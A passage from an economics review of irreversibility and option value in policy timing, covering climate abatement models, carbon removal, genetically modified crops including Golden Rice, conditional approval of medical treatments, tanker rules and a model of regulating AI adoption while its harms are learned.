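which gives about 46 billion tons. The prospect of learning therefore reduces emissions by about 4 billion tons. But if the first ton were worth only $160, society would emit 30 billion tons with or without the prospect of news, because neither outcome would make it want to remove any.

Bretteville and Aaheim (2003), in *Option Values and the Timing of Climate Policy*, use a two-period model where damage rises with the square of the concentration. In this model, early abatement has an option value if, and only if, there is some chance that society will later want to abate more than it emits. Likewise, waiting has an option value only if society might later want to reverse its investment in abatement and be unable to.

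The result also depends on how damage rises with the greenhouse gas concentration. Parry (1992), in *Option Values and Global Warming Irreversibilities*, found no option value when damage is proportional to the concentration. The harm from a ton emitted today then does not depend on later emissions, so being unable to make emissions negative later does not make today's ton more harmful. Pindyck's basic model uses proportional damage. Parry found that when damage rises faster than the concentration, irreversibility and learning could justify either more or less action now, with more action likely only under extreme climate change scenarios.

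Alistair and David Ulph (1997) could not determine with Epstein's test whether the prospect of learning raises or lowers emissions today, so they derived another condition. According to Fisher, it says that the prospect of learning lowers emissions today if the floor on emissions would already constrain a society in the second period when it expected to learn nothing. This condition is demanding, since in the illustration such a society would have to emit more than 57 billion tons in the first period and then want to emit nothing in the second. But it is sufficient, not necessary, because the prospect of learning also lowers emissions today when that society would emit 50 billion tons in the first period and 7 billion in the second.

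### Why sunk costs prevailed in the early models

Kolstad's 1992 model has three periods and a permanent pollutant. Faster learning lowers first-period emissions if none of the cost of control is sunk, but can raise or lower them if some of it is. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad 1996) reaches the same conclusion with two periods, a floor on emissions and durable equipment. Which irreversibility dominates depends on how quickly the pollutant decays compared with the equipment, and on how much damage society expects. If learning is slow compared with both decay rates, it does not affect the decision.

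In *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (1996), Kolstad added learning and durable equipment to DICE to see what happens with realistic values. The accumulation of greenhouse gases had no significant effect on the value of waiting for information, and sunk control capital had a small one. Fisher attributes the first result to the fact that the floor on emissions never binds in these simulations. A society that controls too little at first can make up for it with slightly more control later, and it would not want negative emissions in any of Kolstad's scenarios. Kolstad also found that a temporary carbon tax might be better than a permanent one because it preserves more flexibility.

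Ulph and Ulph obtained a similar result when they applied their condition in an existing climate model. For most parameter values, society should abate less today if it expects to learn more about the damage. Both simulations therefore favoured waiting, but the floor on emissions affected neither result. They are evidence that society was unlikely to want negative emissions under the damage estimates of the 1990s, and they do not show which irreversibility is stronger when both apply.

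Fisher and Narain tried to give lasting damage a larger role. In their two-period model, society divides a fixed income between consumption and abatement equipment. At the start of the second period, it learns whether a climate event, such as a large rise in temperature, has occurred and whether the resulting damage is high or low. Fisher and Narain can vary how fast the greenhouse gases decay and how much it costs society to turn equipment back into consumption. They also let the risk of the event depend on the concentration of gases, and so partly on society's own decisions.

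When Fisher described an early draft in 2000, he thought that the accumulation of greenhouse gases mattered more, and sunk capital less, than Kolstad and the Ulphs had found. In the numerical version, which Fisher and Narain based on DICE, sunk capital had the larger effect. The best first-period investment rose from zero when the equipment was entirely sunk to about $30 billion when society could convert it freely, but it stayed between $18.6 billion and $20 billion as the decay of the gases varied from none to complete. In the version published in 2003, Fisher and Narain again concluded that sunk capital had a stronger effect than either the persistence of the gases or the dependence of risk on their concentration.

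Their explanation is that each period lasts ten years, and the concentration of greenhouse gases changes little in ten years whatever the decay rate. This is a fair reason to think that a decade's delay adds only modestly to the stock. But the model ends after the second period, so a gas that stays in the air for centuries can do only one more decade of harm. A model with that horizon is almost bound to understate environmental irreversibility, and the comparison of $30 billion with less than $2 billion should not be applied to real climate policy.

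Caron and Ohndorf, in *Irreversibility and Optimal Timing of Climate Policy*, surveyed the modelling work and reported that sunk abatement capital generally appears to be the stronger irreversibility, which gives delay an option value. Most of the models support this, but several of those share features that weaken the effect of irreversible climate damage.

### Small changes that reverse the ranking

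Bretteville and Aaheim report that Brekke and Lystad (2000) noticed that abatement capital never wears out in Kolstad's model, and found that his conclusion reverses when the capital depreciates even slowly. Society can correct excessive abatement by not replacing equipment that wears out, but it has no similar way around the floor on emissions.

Torvanger (1997) extended the analysis to three periods and let the probability of irreversible climate change depend on emissions. In that model, environmental irreversibility dominates. Aaheim (2003) found that both irreversibilities could substantially change the best level of abatement, but that they roughly cancelled out when the government updated its policy often.

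The time horizon can also reverse the ranking. Narain and Fisher studied the steady state, the long-run position in which investment only replaces equipment as it wears out. Whether the equipment is sunk makes no difference there, because nobody wants to convert it, but a longer-lasting pollutant still calls for more investment. Their model has no learning, so this result concerns the direct cost of being unable to reverse a decision, not option value. They also consider the steady state less relevant to climate policy than how soon and how strictly to control emissions now, when equipment is most sunk.

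Bretteville and Aaheim separate option values from a third effect that the earlier comparisons tend to mix in. A government that guesses wrong has to change course, and changing course is costly even when nothing is irreversible. If it abated too little, it has to catch up with more expensive cuts later, and if it abated too much, some of the early effort was worth less than it paid. Ha-Duong (1998), in *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices*, even defines environmental irreversibility as the risk of having to accelerate abatement if the worse outcome occurs, which includes much of this cost. In Bretteville and Aaheim's rule, the government should act early if

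climate option value + cost of adjusting after too little abatement > investment option value + cost of adjusting after too much.

The rule shows that a government may have good reason to act early even when the floor will never bind, as in Kolstad's simulations. Bretteville and Aaheim also find that sunk investment reduces the weight of future climate effects, just as a higher discount rate would, and that the reduction is smaller when periods are longer.

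In the two-period models, society learns the true damage at a known date. Bretteville and Aaheim doubt that research will provide this knowledge, and note that better science widened the range of projected warming between 1995 and 2001. They expect most learning to come from the passage of time, as it did with oil prices. Most forecasts in the early 1980s put the price in 2000 far too high. A forecast made in 1999 would have been much closer, although in their view nobody understood oil prices any better by then. A government can learn this way whether or not it has started to abate, but it learns gradually, and the extra emissions from waiting accumulate in the meantime.

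### An option to pollute and an option to clean up

Pommeret and Prieur combine the floor on emissions with a sunk policy cost in a model without a final date. Society gains B from each ton it emits and suffers damage of θM² a year, where M is the stock and θ is the intensity of the damage. As in Pindyck's model, θ moves at random with volatility σ, and it grows on average at a rate α. Let ρ be the discount rate and δ the decay rate. One more ton then does expected harm of 2θM/(ρ + 2δ − α) over its life. Under the net present value rule, society emits until this harm equals B, which happens when

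θM = B(ρ + 2δ − α)/2.

If society cannot remove pollution, it should stop earlier, at

θM = [β/(1 + β)] × B(ρ + 2δ − α)/2,

where β is the positive solution of ½σ²β(β + 1) = (α − δ)β + ρ + δ. By not emitting a ton today, society keeps the option to emit it later, if θ turns out low. More uncertainty lowers β and so lowers the best amount of pollution.

Pommeret and Prieur use a discount rate of 5 percent, a decay rate of half a percent, growth in θ of 3 percent and a volatility of 20 percent. With those values β is about 1.79, and society should emit a ton only if the benefit of emitting it is at least 1.56 times the expected harm. Pindyck applies the same kind of hurdle multiple to policy rather than to pollution.

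The second option is a policy that society can use only once. Society pays K for every ton in the stock and reduces the stock to the level it would choose afterwards. Before using the policy, society holds both options, and the value of each depends on the other. The chance of a future clean-up makes a ton emitted today less harmful on average, so it encourages pollution, especially when the clean-up is cheap. Value matching and smooth pasting for the clean-up, together with a similar pair of conditions for emissions, give four equations, which Pommeret and Prieur solve numerically.

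They report that the two effects cancel when K is around 10, so that a government could ignore both irreversibilities and still choose the right amount of pollution. At their calibrated K of 27.28, which they take from the carbon tax for 2005 in the 2007 version of DICE, society should pollute less than the net present value rule implies. Solving their equations again with the same parameters gives the following levels of pollution before the clean-up, for a given θ:

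| Policy cost K | Best pollution as a share of the level under the net present value rule |
|---|---|
| 7.5 | 104% |
| 10 | 93% |
| 27.28 | 77% |
| 50 | 72% |
| No clean-up possible | 64% |

In this calculation the effects cancel when K is a little over 8, somewhat below the published figure. The range in which the option to clean up prevails is very narrow. Pommeret and Prieur set B at 7.14, and if K were lower than that, society could profit without limit by emitting extra tons just before the clean-up, because each ton would earn more than it added to the clean-up cost.

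According to the paper's results section, the irreversibility of pollution prevails at 27.28, but according to its conclusion, the irreversibility of the policy does. The first account fits the model, because the floor on emissions is what brings pollution below the level of the net present value rule. But neither account describes the whole outcome, since greater uncertainty makes society both emit less and wait for a higher θM before paying for the clean-up. The irreversibility of pollution therefore prevails in the decision about how much to emit, and the irreversibility of the policy prevails in the decision about when to clean up. A government can thus have reason to restrain emissions now and still postpone an expensive one-time policy.

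The dollar values deserve little confidence. Pommeret and Prieur derive B from world output per ton of carbon emitted. In 2005 the world emitted roughly 8 billion tons of carbon and produced roughly $50 trillion of output, which is several thousand dollars a ton, so a B of 7.14 makes sense only in thousands of dollars. But the carbon tax of 27.28 is in plain dollars, and they describe it as a price per ton of carbon dioxide, not of carbon. In matching units, K would be far below B, where the model has no solution. Average output per ton is also a poor measure of what society loses by emitting one ton less, because firms can usually give up the least valuable emissions first. The calibration therefore cannot establish that environmental irreversibility prevailed at 2005 carbon prices, though it does show that sunk policy costs need not prevail once lasting pollution has its own option value.

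In the published version, *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Timing* (2013), Pommeret and Prieur replaced the 2009 model's one-time reduction in the pollution stock with a policy that increases the rate at which nature absorbs pollution. They present their figures as a numerical example. The values of 10 and 27.28 come from the 2009 model. Pommeret and Prieur expected the 2009 result to be weaker if society could use the policy more than once, since pollution would then be less of a problem.

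### Carbon removal and stranded capital

For carbon dioxide, taking existing pollution out of the environment means carbon removal, so the 2009 model can be read as an analysis of what happens when society expects removal to become available at a known cost. The price of removal then replaces the floor on emissions, and the cheaper removal is, the weaker the case for limiting emissions today.

In the earlier illustration, which had no removal, the prospect of learning reduced first-period emissions from 50 to about 46 billion tons. At that level, one more ton does about $115 of harm if the harm proves high, so removal would affect emissions only if it cost less than that. If removal cost $110 a ton, society would emit 47.5 billion tons in the first period. At $100, the value of a later ton of emissions, it would emit the full 50 billion, and environmental irreversibility would no longer affect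 the decision.

That reasoning assumes that removal will work at the expected cost and necessary scale. If the cost is uncertain, the floor still binds when removal turns out to be expensive, and early abatement keeps some of its option value. Removal plants are also sunk investments, so a government would have reason to wait before building them, which leaves carbon in the air for longer.

Removing carbon dioxide from the air does not necessarily reverse the damage it has caused. Fisher's example is the West Antarctic ice sheet, whose disintegration would raise the sea by five or six metres. Removing carbon dioxide afterwards would not restore the ice on any timescale that matters to people on the coast. Removal can prevent this kind of damage only if it lowers the concentration before it crosses a critical level. Cheap removal therefore weakens Torvanger's result, that environmental irreversibility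 dominates when emissions raise the probability of an irreversible change, less than it weakens results that rest only on the floor.

The models also leave out part of the sunk cost of waiting. In Fisher and Narain's model, society either consumes its income or invests it in abatement, so waiting ties up no capital. In a real economy, a utility that postpones abatement may build a coal plant, which becomes stranded capital if alarming news forces it to close early.

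Suppose a utility has to replace an old plant and can build either a coal plant for $1 billion or a low-carbon plant for $1.3 billion, with equal running costs. If it builds the low-carbon plant and climate damage proves low, it will have wasted $0.3 billion. If it builds the coal plant, damage proves high and the plant has to close almost at once, it will have wasted $1 billion. At even odds, the expected waste is $0.15 billion for the low-carbon plant and $0.5 billion for the coal plant, so sunk costs favour acting early in this example. The coal plant is the better choice only if the chance of high damage is below about 23 percent, or if the plant would run long enough before closing to recover much of its cost.

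Sunk costs favour waiting most clearly when abatement means adding equipment to an existing plant, as with Pindyck's scrubbers. Fisher and Narain suggest that a government with several ways to reduce emissions should prefer those it can most easily convert to other uses. By the same reasoning, a utility that can keep its old plant running for a few more years at little cost need not sink money into either new plant until it knows more about the damage.

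## Releasing new technologies: genetically modified crops and medical treatments

A climate policy incurs sunk costs to prevent lasting damage, whereas a regulator that releases a new technology may cause irreversible harm. Delaying release gives up the technology's benefits, some of which cannot be recovered later.

Genetically modified crops are the most studied example. In June 1999, five European Union member states declared that they would block new approvals until the European Commission proposed further legislation. The agricultural economist Justus Wesseler writes in *The Science, Politics and Trade of Agricultural Biotechnology* that irreversible costs were a major concern behind this quasi-moratorium.

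### Effects that outlast the crop

Wesseler and two Belgian colleagues count an effect as irreversible if it continues, or costs something extra, after farmers stop planting a genetically modified crop. Higher yields are reversible, because they end with the last harvest. The spread of the crop's new genes to wild relatives is an irreversible cost. A crop that needs less pesticide also brings an irreversible benefit, which Pindyck calls a sunk benefit, because it prevents chronic illness and losses of wildlife that a later ban on the pesticide would not repair.

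In *Irreversible costs and benefits of transgenic crops*, Demont, Wesseler and Tollens illustrate the difference with a farmer who needs a new planting machine, at a net cost of €1,600, to grow a modified sugar beet. The beet will bring in an extra €300 or €100 a year forever, with equal odds, and the farmer will learn which after one year. At a discount rate of 10 percent, buying the machine now is worth €400 and waiting a year is worth €636. A one-time grant of €500, which the farmer keeps whatever happens, raises these values to €900 and €864, so buying now is better. If the grant is instead a loan that the farmer must repay after ten years, waiting is better again. Avoided pesticide damage works like the grant because it reduces the net loss from a mistaken release.

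Pest resistance is harder to classify. Bt maize produces a protein from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* that kills certain insects, and the insects can evolve resistance to it. Biologists have argued that this resistance is reversible because it fades once farmers stop using the toxin. Demont and colleagues reply with an example in which resistance appears after four years and disappears three years later, but costs €1,600 beyond the lost benefits. Planting now is worth €60, while waiting a year for news about prices is worth €171. Without the €1,600 cost, planting at once would be better. Even resistance that eventually disappears can therefore justify waiting if it costs enough while it lasts.

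### The highest tolerable irreversible cost

Let W be the present value of the reversible benefits of release, net of reversible costs. Let R be the irreversible benefits and I the irreversible costs. Release is then worth W + R − I. Demont, Wesseler and Tollens (2002), in *Biodiversity versus Transgenic Sugar Beet*, assume that W moves at random in the same way as the harm per ton in Pindyck's model, and that I and R are known. Value matching and smooth pasting then give the rule to release the crop when

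W ≥ m(I − R),

where m is the hurdle multiple. If R is larger than I, there is no net irreversible loss for waiting to avoid, and the regulator should release the crop at once.

Economists can estimate W from farm accounts and market models, but they have little idea of I. Demont and colleagues therefore turn the rule round and ask how large the irreversible costs could be before release became a mistake:

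I* = W/m + R.

Suppose the reversible benefits are 100, the irreversible benefits are 10 and the multiple is 2. The ceiling on irreversible costs is then 100/2 + 10, or 60. The net present value rule would allow irreversible costs of up to 110, so a crop with irreversible costs of 80 would pass that rule, but its release should wait. Another 10 of irreversible benefits would raise the ceiling by 10, while another 10 of reversible benefits would raise it by only 5.

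### Sugar beet and maize in Europe

The sugar beet in the 2002 study tolerates broad-spectrum herbicides such as glyphosate, which makes weeding cheaper. Demont and colleagues estimated its reversible benefits with a model of the European sugar market. They assumed that European farmers would adopt the beet half as fast as American farmers had adopted a similar soybean, until it covered 75 percent of the beet area. The irreversible benefits came from lower pesticide use and less carbon dioxide from tractors on spraying trips. They estimated the hurdle multiples from the growth and volatility of beet farmers' margins between 1973 and 1995.

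Wesseler, Scatasta and Nillesen (2007) applied the same method to maize in *The Maximum Incremental Social Tolerable Irreversible Costs (MISTICs)*. The table gives yearly amounts per hectare planted with the modified crop. The maize figures come from Wesseler's presentation of the results and include European farm subsidies.

| Crop and place | Reversible benefits (€) | Irreversible benefits (€) | Hurdle multiple | Highest tolerable irreversible cost (€) |
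|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar beet, EU | 199 | 1.59 | 1.67 | 121 |
| Sugar beet, France | 179 | 1.05 | 1.25 | 145 |
| Sugar beet, Finland | 251 | 0.74 | 3.69 | 69 |
| Bt maize, France | 204 | 0.81 | 1.14 | 179 |
| Bt maize, Greece | 280 | 1.03 | 1.79 | 157 |

For sugar beet in the European Union, the ceiling is €103 million a year, or about €1 per household. Keeping the crop off the market would forgo reversible benefits of about €169 million a year.

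Demont and colleagues have drawn opposite conclusions from these figures. In 2002 they doubted that the average household would accept the perceived loss of biodiversity for as little as €1 a year, which would justify the moratorium. In the later paper they doubted that the damage could reach the ceiling, because the ceiling was 76 times the irreversible benefits and both involved the same kinds of environmental effect. The second argument is weak because the irreversible benefits come from a modest change in spraying and fuel use, and their small size doesn't indicate how costly it would be if a gene spread to wild beet.

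The maize results are similar. The ceiling for Bt maize in France was €54 million a year, which is €0.90 per person but €467 per maize-farming household. Wesseler and colleagues describe this as a dilemma for decision-makers. Dividing the sum among more people does not change whether total harm exceeds it, but the difference shows that farmers would receive the gains while everyone else shared the risk. The researchers also cite surveys suggesting that consumers would pay more than €1 a year to avoid modified maize. Part of that amount probably reflects what people want to eat, and labels can let them avoid a food that stays on the market.

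The estimates of reversible benefits are also fragile. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty and the Adoption of Transgenic Crops* (Scatasta, Wesseler and Demont, 2005) used field trials to estimate the benefits of Bt maize in France at minus €18 million a year for animal feed and plus €1 million for human food. The 2007 maize study used yields and costs from a 2004 French field trial and estimated plus €62 million a year. If the earlier figure for feed maize was right, farmers had no reason to plant it and the question of a ceiling did not arise. Wesseler and colleagues also state that France gave up about €310 million in five years without Bt maize, while Spain, which planted it, gained €135 million. These totals are the model's own annual averages multiplied by five, so they can't be used to test the model.

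### A small chance of a very large loss

The hurdle multiple in these studies measures uncertainty about farm incomes, not about ecological harm. It is almost three times as high in Finland as in France, although a gene that escaped into wild plants would be no easier to remove in France. So a ceiling of €121 makes no allowance for how little anyone knows about the ecological harm.

The ceiling can still be converted into a tolerable probability of disaster. At the 10.5 percent discount rate in the sugar beet study, €103 million a year has a present value of about €980 million. If the only irreversible cost were a disaster costing €1 trillion in today's money, release would be acceptable if the probability of that disaster were no more than about one in a thousand. For a loss of €100 trillion, the limit would be about one in a hundred thousand. Nobody can estimate such probabilities from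 farm accounts. Because the model treats the irreversible cost I as known, it also leaves out the value of waiting for research that might reduce the uncertainty about them.

Waiting may not produce that research, however. Most of the gene-transfer studies that Demont and colleagues reviewed suggest that field trials cannot predict what will happen once farmers grow the crops outside controlled conditions. To that extent, regulators learn by releasing the crops, so a small or local release may be worth more than its direct benefits.

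Under a strong reading of the precautionary principle, even the slightest chance of a catastrophe outweighs any benefit, because the possible loss is infinite. Wesseler answers with an argument from the philosopher Henk van den Belt, who compares this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the claim that one should live as if God exists because the possible reward is infinite. Someone who cannot rule out a second god who punishes worship of the first has an equally good reason not to worship. Likewise, nobody can rule out that refusing a technology would lead to a catastrophe, such as a famine that a better crop would have prevented. The objection defeats arguments from infinite losses, but not arguments from a large finite loss whose probability rests on evidence. According to the OECD chapter, waiting can be worthwhile even when the probabilities are unknown, if it reveals them.

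### What the delay of Golden Rice cost

With Golden Rice, most of the irreversible loss comes from waiting. Its developers inserted two genes so that the grain contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, report that lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and that more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Wesseler and Zilberman estimated what India lost by not introducing the rice in 2002, when breeders had expected the first varieties. They classed about three quarters of the health benefits as irreversible, because these came from preventing deaths, blindness and eye scarring.

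The calculation starts from a pessimistic estimate of how well the rice would work, with each year of healthy life valued at $500. After the costs of publicity and breeding, the rice would bring benefits worth $2.764 billion in present value. Against this, Wesseler and Zilberman set an unknown "perceived cost", G, which stands for everything that made the government hesitate, including political pressure. Releasing the rice at once is worth $2.764 billion − G. If the government waits, it learns at some random date, on average after ten years, whether the concerns were justified. There is an even chance that they were not, in which case it releases the rice then. At a discount rate of 3 percent, waiting is worth

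½ × 0.772 × $2.764 billion = $1.067 billion,

where 0.772 is the average discount factor for the date of the news. A government that preferred to wait must therefore have put G at $1.697 billion or more, which is about $199 million a year over ten years. The delay also cost India about 1.4 million years of healthy life between 2002 and 2012.

Wesseler and Zilberman infer the $199 million from the delay, not from any direct measure of people's fears, and they assume that the government weighed costs and benefits as their model does. In the model, the inferred cost is always 61 percent of the benefits, so a higher estimate of the rice's benefits implies a higher perceived cost. In their optimistic scenario, the same delay implies a perceived cost of $11.6 billion.

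The $1.697 billion also makes sense only as an average. If it were the harm in the case where the concerns proved justified, it would be smaller than the benefits, and the government should release the rice even after the bad news. If the concerns had even odds of proving justified, the harm in that case would have to be about $3.4 billion. A regulator who feared a far larger disaster at a far lower probability could have the same average, so an observer could not tell from the delay which of these the regulator believed.

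In the model, a perceived cost weighs more in a government's approval decision when the government expects an answer sooner, because it loses less by waiting. Each dollar of perceived cost counts as $1.63 of ordinary cost when the answer is ten years away on average, and as $1.94 when it is one year away. Wesseler and Zilberman conclude that opponents gain most by raising new concerns shortly before a decision.

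Critics objected that the rice was not ready in 2002 and that there were other ways to treat the deficiency. Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) replied in *Golden Rice* that regulation had slowed the breeding, because developers had to cross a single approved genetic insertion into local varieties one after another. They accepted that cheap alternatives would make the rice unnecessary but pointed out that the deficiency persisted in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa.

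If the first objection is right and breeders could not have finished before 2007 under any rules, the estimated loss up to 2012 falls from 1.4 million healthy years to about 660,000. That is still a heavy loss, and it supports the main point that delay can do permanent harm. But the share due to regulation depends on when breeders could have finished, which the model takes as given.

The Philippines approved Golden Rice for commercial planting in July 2021. The Court of Appeals revoked the permit in April 2024, according to the national rice institute, PhilRice, which then asked the Supreme Court to reverse the ruling. The Supreme Court was still reviewing the case in December 2025, according to a US Department of Agriculture report covered in Manila Bulletin's *Philippines genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). The country has not rejected modified rice in general, since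 a variety high in iron and zinc received approval in April 2026, according to *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) by ISAAA, an organisation that promotes biotech crops. A permit that a court can revoke is a weaker commitment than the models assume, although revoking it would not remove any genes that had already spread.

### Approving a treatment while testing it

Health services face a similar choice when a new treatment looks promising but the evidence is limited. Approval sinks money into equipment and training. It can also end the research, because few patients will join a trial that might give them the old treatment when they can already get the new one. Waiting for the trial denies the treatment to patients who are ill now, and approval may come too late for them.

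Besides approving or rejecting a treatment, a health service can make one of two intermediate decisions. Under "only in research", patients receive the treatment only as part of a study. Under "approval with research", everyone can have it while the study continues. Karl Claxton and colleagues at the University of York analysed these choices in 2012 for NICE, the body that advises the English health service on which treatments to fund. One of their cases was a treatment for angina in which a machine inflates cuffs around the patient's legs in time with the heartbeat. The machines are a sunk cost, and it was uncertain how long the relief would last.

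A simplified example shows how to value the options. Suppose a treatment will be in use for ten years before something better replaces it. Its yearly benefit, after running costs, is either £30 million or minus £10 million, with equal odds. The equipment costs £20 million, and a trial that costs £5 million will reveal the truth in three years. Leaving out discounting and the results for the few patients in the trial, the options are worth the following amounts:

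| Decision | If the treatment works (£ million) | If it does not (£ million) | Average (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve without research | 280 | −120 | 80 |
| Approve with research | 275 | −55 | 110 |
| Only in research | 185 | −5 | 90 |

Approval with research is best, because patients benefit during the trial and the health service can withdraw the treatment if it fails. If approval made the trial impossible, the health service should allow the treatment only in research, even though immediate approval has a positive net present value.

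Sunk costs can lead to the same decision when the trial could continue. If the equipment cost more than £60 million, it would be better to wait for the results before buying it. The decision also depends on whether the treatment could be withdrawn. If doctors and patients would keep using it after approval whatever the trial found, approval with research would be worth £75 million, less than the £90 million from restricting the treatment to research.

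This approach suits treatments that harm only the patients who receive them, and whose harm stops growing once the health service withdraws the treatment. In the example, three years of an ineffective treatment cost £30 million, and approval with research remains better than approval only in research as long as that loss is below £70 million. A technology that could do much more damage before the results arrived, or whose damage would keep spreading after withdrawal, would fail this test even if it was very likely to be beneficial.

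### Double hulls and the designs they closed off

A government can also close off alternatives to a technology by making it compulsory, as with scrubbers. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill off Alaska in 1989, the United States required new oil tankers to have two hulls and ordered owners to refit or retire single-hull ships by 2015. Dikos and Sgouridis argue in *Double Hull Phase-In in the Maritime Industry* that the rule sank money in one design and removed the incentive to develop better ones. International rules allowed equivalent designs, but the US Coast Guard accepted none, so shipowners who wanted to serve American ports built double hulls. Yet reports for the Coast Guard had found that a rival design, the mid-deck tanker, worked better in high-energy accidents.

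The numerical results are mixed. Using Pindyck's two-date model and a policy cost of $9 billion, Dikos and Sgouridis found that the government should adopt the policy immediately if a ton of oil does at least $2,329 of harm a year. Their estimate of the harm is $52,085, far above that threshold. But this figure seems to be the total cost of a spilled ton, and their formula counts it again every year while the oil slowly disappears. If the cost is counted only once per ton, waiting five years for better information is worth about $0.7 billion more than acting immediately. In their more general version of the model, the benefits needed to justify adoption range from 2.59 to 10.18 times the costs.

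Dikos and Sgouridis then added rare, large spills to the model and found that the government should act earlier than a model of steady pollution implies. This result is relevant to any technology whose harm comes mainly from a few extreme events. However, the spills in their model only add oil, so part of the effect comes from higher average pollution rather than from uncertainty.

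## Models of AI adoption while its harms are still being learned

A new crop or medical treatment affects one industry, but artificial intelligence can spread to almost all of them, so regulators also have to consider how fast it should spread. In 2023 an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute called on AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. At the time, economists had done little work on whether slowing a promising technology could make sense. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024), first circulated as a working paper in 2023, presents a model in which it can.

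### A disaster that may or may not be coming

In the model, every sector of the economy uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have harmful uses that nobody has discovered yet, in which case a disaster strikes at a random date. Acemoglu and Lensman have in mind harms such as mass unemployment, disinformation that damages democracy and AI-aided cyberattacks. After the disaster, every sector that uses the new technology does damage each year, and some of them cannot switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that students were learning less.

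Society learns by waiting. If μ₀ is the initial probability that a disaster is coming, and λ is the yearly rate at which it would then arrive, the probability after t years without one is

μ = μ₀e^(−λt)/(μ₀e^(−λt) + 1 − μ₀).

Let O and N be the productivity of the old and new technologies, which grow at the rates g_O and g_N, and let r be the discount rate. With the new technology a sector produces aN, where a measures how well the technology suits it, and after a disaster it does damage of dN a year. The sector should use the new technology if

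aN − O > μλη[O/(r − g_O) + (d − a)N/(r − g_N)].

- aN − O is the extra output this year.
- μλη is the yearly chance that the disaster strikes and traps the sector, where η is the probability that a sector cannot switch back.
- O/(r − g_O) is the present value of the old technology's future output, which a trapped sector loses.
- (d − a)N/(r − g_N) is the present value of the new technology's future damage, less its output.

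The main version of the model assumes that d is at least as large as a, so a trapped sector never does more good than harm.

Before the disaster, a sector can abandon the new technology at any time without cost, so today's choice affects only this year's output and this year's risk of being trapped. Acemoglu and Lensman describe gradual adoption as a way to learn before taking a risk, but their condition for adoption depends only on what society believes now, not on how much more it expects to learn. It therefore contains no quasi-option value, unlike the valley example. Society waits because the risk is too high, and adopts as the risk falls.

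### Forty years to full adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the model with a 20 percent initial probability of disaster, an expected arrival time of 20 years if one is coming, and a 50 percent chance that a sector cannot switch back. Damage is uniformly distributed across sectors from one to five times output. The old technology grows by 2 percent a year. The new one starts out equally productive and grows either 0.6 or 1.8 percentage points faster. The discount rate is 4 percent.

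The condition then gives the following shares of sectors that should have adopted if no disaster has struck. The last column shows what unregulated firms would do if they considered only the square root of d, as in one of Acemoglu and Lensman's examples.

| Years without a disaster | Probability that one is coming | Best adoption, 0.6-point advantage | Best adoption, 1.8-point advantage | Unregulated adoption, 0.6-point advantage |
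|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% | 7% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% | 92% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% | 100% |

The first row shows zero partly because a technology that is no better than the old one offers no gain on the first day. Even the least harmful sectors should adopt immediately only if the new technology starts out more than 25 percent more productive than the old one. Each year, these sectors face a 0.5 percent chance of losing future output worth 50 times the current year's output.

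The growth advantages come from a 2023 forecast by the consulting firm McKinsey. The 20 percent figure is double the median estimate of existential risk in a 2022 survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser harms too. The arrival time, the range of damage and the share of trapped sectors are assumptions. None of these figures is a current estimate for AI, and the timetable is sensitive to them. If a disaster would arrive after five years on average instead of 20, each year without one would be more reassuring, and 71 percent of sectors should have adopted AI after 20 years instead of 3 percent.

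### Why faster growth can slow adoption

After about 22 years, the best level of adoption is lower for the faster-growing technology than for the slower one. Suppose that after 30 years a sector produces 100 a year with the old technology, and that any damage from the new one would equal twice its own output. With the 0.6-point growth advantage, switching gains 19.7 that year against an expected loss of 17.9, so the sector should switch. With the 1.8-point advantage, the gain is 71.6 but the expected loss is 119.9, so the sector should not switch.

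The loss grows so much because damage is proportional to the technology's productivity, which grows forever. When that growth rate is close to the discount rate, distant damage hardly shrinks in present value, and the best level of adoption falls to zero as the two rates converge.

That result depends on a trapped sector continuing to upgrade a technology that society knows to be harmful. If the sector could freeze the technology at its level when the disaster struck, the expected loss in the faster-growing case would be only 12.3, and the sector should switch. With a freeze, faster growth would always favour earlier adoption. The result therefore applies much more to systems that keep improving by themselves, or that nobody can stop others from improving, than to a school stuck with its current software.

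Acemoglu and Lensman also point out that faster growth reduces the loss from a short delay. A ten-year delay forgoes 13 percent of the present value of the technology's output if it grows by 2.6 percent a year, but only 2 percent if it grows by 3.8 percent. This is because the technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it, so a sector that waits loses the benefits of those ten years but can then adopt the latest version. If the technology improved only once sectors started using it, the delay would forgo 33 percent at either growth rate.

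So only adoption can be irreversible in this model, which makes the case for delay stronger than it would be if some losses from delay were permanent.

The abstract of the 2023 working paper states that faster growth slows adoption if damage is proportional to productivity. The published 2024 version adds that the damage must also be large. It also shows that faster growth speeds up adoption in sectors where the technology would still produce more than it destroyed after a disaster, because the technology eventually becomes worth using there even if the disaster happens. But when the size of the damage is uncertain, any chance that it will be large is a reason to wait longer, even if the expected damage is small.

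### Taxes and sandboxes

Firms adopt too early because they ignore harm to others. If a firm bears only fN of the yearly damage, a government can correct its decision with a yearly tax on using the new technology before any disaster:

tax = μλη(d − f)N/(r − g_N).

In a sector where d is 4 and f is 2, the tax starts at 71 percent of the sector's output and falls to 19 percent after 30 quiet years. In money terms, the tax eventually falls to zero only if λ exceeds g_N, that is, if society becomes reassured faster than the technology grows.

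A single tax for all sectors can delay adoption but cannot change the order in which sectors adopt. It can produce the best outcome only if the sectors that harm society most also bear the most damage themselves. This condition may fail for social media. Acemoglu and Lensman note that AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms.

They propose a regulatory sandbox for such cases, in which sectors below a certain level of potential damage may adopt freely and the others have to wait until a set date. This differs from the term's usual meaning, a controlled trial. Some policy of this kind always improves on no regulation, and combining it with a tax is better still. The regulator has to know roughly which sectors are the most dangerous. The European Union's AI Act relies on a similar judgment when it designates certain uses as high-risk.

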